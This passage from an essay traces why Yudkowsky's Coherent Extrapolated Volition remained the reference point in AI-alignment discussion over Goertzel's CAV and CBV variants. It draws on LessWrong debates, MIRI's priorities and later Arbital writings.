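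Goertzel's names for his variants also helped keep CEV the reference point. "Coherent aggregated volition" and "coherent blended volition" each change one word of the original, so a reader needs to know CEV to see what the new word replaces. Roko Mijic subtitled one of his documents "CEV and variants thereof", and the word "variants" implies that readers should look up the original first.

### Better odds or a guarantee

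Many LessWrong readers wanted an AI that could be proven friendly, which gave them a reason to prefer CEV. Terren had objected that CAV would not provide this, and LessWrong's editors repeat the objection in their entry. Goertzel and Pitt proposed only to improve the odds that an AI would be friendly.

The value of better odds depends on where one starts. If a good blend of people's values doubled the odds that an AI turns out well, someone who thinks the chance of a good outcome is 50% would see it rise to about 67%, a huge improvement. Someone who believes the Scary Idea and puts the chance at 1% would see it rise to about 2%, and would rather keep looking for a proof. One LessWrong reader thought Goertzel's real complaint was that the institute exaggerated how bad a "mere" 95% success would be.

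The variants' lack of provable Friendliness explains some of their reception on LessWrong, but this explanation has two weaknesses. First, CEV offered no guarantee either, and the proof Yudkowsky hoped for would have worked just as well for an AI whose goals came from CAV. Second, people who did not demand a proof also overlooked the variants. Baum, for example, cared about whose views count and how to combine them, and a lack of provable Friendliness would not have put him off.

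### Nobody to argue for the variants

The variants' weaknesses do not explain why CEV stayed the reference point. They left the hardest questions open, including whose wishes count and how much weight each person gets, but CEV had not answered those questions either. A LessWrong critic called CEV about the vaguest idea he had ever seen, and thought it odd that such a clever person had worked on it for so long without making it clearer.

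Goertzel's openness about the gaps in CAV may even have hurt it. He listed six settings that its builders would have to choose, so readers could see that somebody would make those choices. Yudkowsky's eight clauses require just as many decisions, but they are phrased as things that most people would want for themselves, such as knowing more, which makes them harder to object to than a weighting function. This is a guess, since no reader is on record as rejecting CAV for this reason.

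If Goertzel was right that researchers could try out CAV immediately, it had one clear advantage over CEV, but nobody tested it. Published results, even from a few dozen simple programs, would have given later authors something to cite that CEV could not match. Nobody had tested CEV either, so the lack of tests does not explain why CEV led, but it helps explain why CAV never caught up.

Goertzel had little time to run such a test. In 2011 he was running two companies and an open-source AI project, and he held several other posts. He told Muehlhauser that applied projects paid his mortgage and his children's college fees, and that he preferred to spend his remaining time building a human-level AI. OpenCog, one of the platforms he had suggested for the test, was only about half implemented in early 2012, though the simplest version of the test did not need it.

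Goertzel may also have thought the choice of an AI's goals less urgent than CEV's supporters did. At the end of the CAV post he wrote that the main open question was how to keep an AI's goals stable. By April 2012 he doubted that a superintelligence would keep a stupid goal at all. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", that in practice an AI's level of intelligence strongly affects which final goals it is likely to have. If that is right, a well-raised AI would tend towards sensible goals, and its builders would have less need for an elaborate procedure to choose them. Goertzel never said that he had given up CAV for this reason, but it would explain why he did not bring CAV up.

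The institute was not developing CEV much either. Before it was renamed, a LessWrong participant reported that, as far as he knew, nobody there was actively working on the idea. The researchers were busy with decision theory, and Yudkowsky was writing a book about rationality. Muehlhauser, who had joined in September 2011, was trying to publish the basic arguments about superintelligence, which he wished somebody had done ten years earlier.

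The priorities were similar a year later. In Open Philanthropy's October 2013 *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said that his next task was to describe open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook. Muehlhauser reported that another researcher was extending the institute's work on probabilistic metamathematics, which concerns how a system can reason about the truth of its own statements. In Goertzel's division of the problem, that work belongs with the machinery that pursues and preserves a goal.

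Muehlhauser and Helm explained CEV without developing it further, and Goertzel published his variants and then turned to other work. None of them was trying to win an argument about which proposal was best, so later writers had little reason to look beyond the 2004 text, which was the earliest and best known.

### A name for an ideal

CEV also came to serve a purpose that a more practical design could not. On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes it as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence if one could give it any goal. He recommends that the first advanced AI perform a limited task, and that a project's members agree beforehand to aim for CEV with a second one.

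He compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Each would object if the other programmed his own figure into an AI, but they could agree to have the AI work out the answer from the evidence, particularly before either has seen the result. People who disagree about morality might agree on CEV in the same way. For that they need a description they all find fair, but not yet an algorithm. CAV is more detailed, which makes it less attractive as an agreement made in advance because it gives people more to quarrel about.

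An ideal is also hard to refute. If an algorithm extrapolates everyone's wishes and finds that people do not even share a wish to survive, Yudkowsky advises suspecting the algorithm, because somebody has probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate. He applies the same reasoning to a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One could offer her all three and see which she takes, or let her choose her own toppings and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. He writes that CEV's advocates believe anyone who thinks carefully about how to help such people will end up at CEV again. On that view, a successful version of CAV would count as progress on CEV.

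The meaning of the name has changed since 2004. Yudkowsky's version on Arbital asks what people would want if they knew what the AI knows, considered all the arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better. The definition no longer includes "grown up farther together". He also added a possible check in which the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors could veto the result for humanity as a whole. These changes are arguably as large as some of Goertzel's, but because Yudkowsky made them himself, nobody needed a new name. In 2023 he added that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing anyways".

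Others use the name just as loosely. A commenter on *Alignment*, a post about having an AI do what its user would have wanted, congratulated the author on reinventing CEV for a single person, "without the Coherent part". Around 2024, someone else collected links to arguments against CEV, including a comment Marcello had written 16 years earlier. Both the person recommending the idea and the person attacking it expected readers to know the name.

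This explanation fits the evidence best, but it relies heavily on Yudkowsky's own later account of what CEV is for. Baum criticised CEV as a procedure with definite rules about whom to count and how to model them, not as a mere label. The explanation also does not show why this name stuck, since Bostrom's "indirect normativity" is broader and would cover CAV too. CEV probably kept its place because it came first and because the institute, Tarleton and Bostrom all repeated it.

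Even a working system would probably not have displaced the 2004 text. The Habermas Machine does part of what Goertzel and Pitt wanted, but nobody seems to have proposed it as a replacement for CEV. It helps small groups agree on ordinary political questions, while people who cite CEV are usually asking what a superintelligence should do with the world.
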